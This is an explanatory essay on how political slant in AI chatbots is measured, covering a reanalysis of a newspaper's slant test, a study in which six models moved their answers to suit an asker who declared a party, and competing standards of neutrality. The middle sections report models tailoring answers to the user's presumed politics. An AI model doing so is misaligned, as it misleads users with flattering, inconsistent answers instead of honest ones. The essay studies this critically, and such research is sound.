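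The final fall of 18 points came from removing questions, not from any change in the answers. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30 per cent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, to which most Republicans would also say no. The percentages are consistent with a cut from 150 answers to 95, in which case 36 of the 55 dropped answers, or about two-thirds, were left-only. Dropping a question is reasonable when its supposedly right-wing answer has little support on the right. But the critic chose the 30 per cent threshold after the *Post*'s results were public, and a different threshold would have given a different figure.

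The two versions of the test also measure different things. A 30-word answer shows which argument a model gives when it has room for only one, while a long answer shows whether it mentions the other side at all. A model can mention both sides and still favour the same one every time. When the critic had the remaining answers scored for any preference, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's leaned at least slightly left, compared with 29.5 per cent of Claude's. GPT-5.5 can therefore appear slanted in 16 per cent of its answers or in 73 per cent, depending on whether the rubric counts missing arguments or favoured ones.

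The critic used two models as judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which come from the same two companies as the models under test. There is good evidence that this was acceptable for the simple categories. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of 180 labels from the *Post*, and the critic checked 30 of its decisions without seeing its scores and agreed with all of them. The preference scores are less certain because they require the kind of judgement on which Hall and Grimmer found that models and the public differ, and no panel of liberals and conservatives checked them.

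### When the user names a party

Most slant tests present a question without saying who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) examined whether this matters. In April 2026 they gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared each answer with how Democrats and Republicans had answered. For the 500 questions that divided the parties most, they also added a sentence about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

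| Stated identity of the asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (%, range over six models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70 to 77 |
| Progressive Democrat | 85 to 93 |
| Conservative Republican | 14 to 43 |

All six models leaned left when the asker gave no identity and right for the conservative asker. The researchers report that answers moved eight times as far right for a conservative as left for a progressive, with average shifts of 0.081 and 0.010. They measured the shifts by Wasserstein distance, which is how far one set of answers has to move along the response scale to match another.

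"Eight times" overstates how much more strongly the models responded to the conservative than to the progressive, since the ratio is much smaller on other scales. The share of questions on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats shifted by 28 to 62 percentage points for the conservative and 10 to 17 for the progressive, a ratio of roughly three to one. A model that already sides with Democrats on three questions in four has little room to move further left. Log-odds account for this ceiling, and they give a ratio of about two to one when calculated from the midpoints of the ranges in the table.

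Törnberg and Schimmel interpret the shifts as the models adjusting their answers to suit whoever seems to be asking. When they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic option 75 per cent of the time for an asker with no stated identity, 87 per cent for the progressive and 19 per cent for the conservative. When asked to describe the unidentified asker, the models nearly always mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. The left lean in ordinary slant tests may therefore come partly from tailoring answers to an academic who is presumed to be liberal. As the researchers acknowledge, however, a model's account of its reasons may not match what produced its answer.

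A simpler explanation is that the models took "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed, but argue that it was not the only cause. They point out that the models already expected an unidentified asker to want the Democratic answer, although nothing in the question requested one, and that the models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). The correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only six models, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.98. It would also appear if every model ended up at a similar conservative position, since those that started further left would have moved further.

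The researchers also asked the 30 most partisan questions as people with no stated politics. The models answered a student doing civics homework almost the same way as someone who gave no identity. Posing as an "ordinary American" or a retiree moved the answers to the right by less than a tenth as much as posing as a conservative did. The usual left-leaning result therefore seems to describe fairly well what these models tell people who don't reveal their politics, but it poorly describes what they tell declared conservatives.

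People can reveal their politics without naming a party. *Framing the Narrative*, which covers ten models and three countries, found that the models' stances also shifted with politically loaded terms and with assumptions built into the question. The paper recommends that slant tests report both the starting slant and how far answers move between plausible users. A chatbot that remembers past conversations may have information about a user's politics before the user asks anything, so a test in a fresh conversation could miss much of what regular users see.

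### What would count as neutral?

Each of these tests assumes a standard of neutrality, and the choice of standard has practical consequences. Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* calls true neutrality impossible in theory and in practice, and proposes ways to approximate it.

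The panel study comes closest to a standard based on the midpoint of opinion, under which an answer is neutral if a balanced group of readers sees no lean. This gives the public a say and needs no expert to define bias. But the midpoint depends on the country. Public health insurance is a partisan issue in the United States but has broad support among British conservatives, so the same answer cannot be at the midpoint in both countries. The midpoint also changes over time, and it can be wrong. If half the public believed that a safe vaccine was dangerous, an answer halfway between the two views would mislead readers. Hall also warns that a chatbot that always stays in the middle may favour existing policy, which is itself a political position.

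Anthropic's standard is that a chatbot should treat mirrored requests equally. Nobody has to find the political centre to apply it, and a company can check it with thousands of pairs. It works well for tasks such as drafting a speech, where a Democrat and a Republican should get equally good help, but less well when two requests look symmetrical and the evidence favours one side. For example, a chatbot should not answer with equal confidence when asked for the best evidence that the climate is warming and the best evidence that it isn't. Whoever selects the pairs has to decide which disputes are open, and that decision can be slanted.

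Fidelity to evidence handles such cases better. It requires a chatbot to report well-supported findings with the same confidence whichever party they favor. Hall gives an example of a chatbot failing to do this. In February 2024, when asked whether Hitler or Musk's tweeting of memes had harmed society more, Gemini replied that it was up to each person to decide. But evidence can't settle whether the death penalty is right, because people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether a murderer deserves to die. The standard also gives power to whoever decides when the evidence has settled a question.

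Many political questions need more than one of these standards. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends on what the increase would do to jobs and pay, and on how to weigh a worker who earns more against one who isn't hired. A good answer would report the research on the first part, including where economists disagree, and give the strongest case for each side on the second. Coders could score the two parts separately, with economists checking the first and a panel of liberals and conservatives rating the second. A single slant score for the whole answer would not show whether readers objected to the facts or to the weight given to each side's values.
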